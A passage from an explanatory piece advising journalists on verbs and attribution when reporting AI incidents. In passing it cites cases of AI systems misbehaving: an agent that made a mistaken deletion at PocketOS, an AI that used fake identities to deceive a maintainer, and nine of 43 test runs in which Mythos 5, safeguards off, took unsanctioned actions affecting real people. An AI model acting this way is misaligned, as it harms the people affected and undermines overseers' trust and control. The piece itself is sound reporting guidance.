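"Trying" attributes a goal to the agent, and the evidence for that goal is the sequence of events and the agent's later reply. Readers can see what kind of situation is dangerous and which two companies could have changed it. The sentence still omits Cursor's guardrails, Anthropic's training, the missing independent backup and the dispute over whether narrower tokens would have helped. It is also too long for a headline. A shorter version might name only PocketOS, which would be unfair and could mislead readers as much as a badly chosen verb, because Railway had more direct control over whether a mistaken deletion was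 permanent.

### Tests a writer can apply

Before using a mental verb, a writer can ask what evidence supports it apart from the system's own words. In July, Anthropic had little more than Claude's statements to support "believed", so "stated" would have been the correct verb. By September, it had results from reruns with altered evidence and could defend a stronger claim. Most reporters cannot run such experiments, but they can ask the developer whether anyone has.

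Writers can also try the plainest accurate verb and check whether it changes what readers would expect. A chatbot that "invented a court case" is as worrying as one that "hallucinated" it, so the plainer word is enough. But replacing "used fake identities to deceive a maintainer" with "created additional accounts" would leave out the deception, which is the reason for concern.

Reports should define or replace words that imply blame, such as "reckless", "negligent", "dishonest" and "rogue". "Carried on after signs that the targets were real" is longer than "reckless", but it describes what the system did and lets readers judge it. Similarly, reports can almost always replace "confessed" with "wrote, when asked, that it had broken its rules".

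Whatever verb the writer chooses, readers should be able to find out who gave the system its task, who gave it access and who could have stopped it. This also applies to sentences that describe the system as a machine, and passive sentences need particular scrutiny. If these details don't fit in the headline, they should go in the first paragraph, because many readers won't finish the article.

Finally, a writer should state which system acted, how often and under what conditions. "Claude deceives people" suggests a settled character that the evidence doesn't establish. A specific report can still be alarming. Anthropic counted nine of AISI's 43 runs in which Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations.
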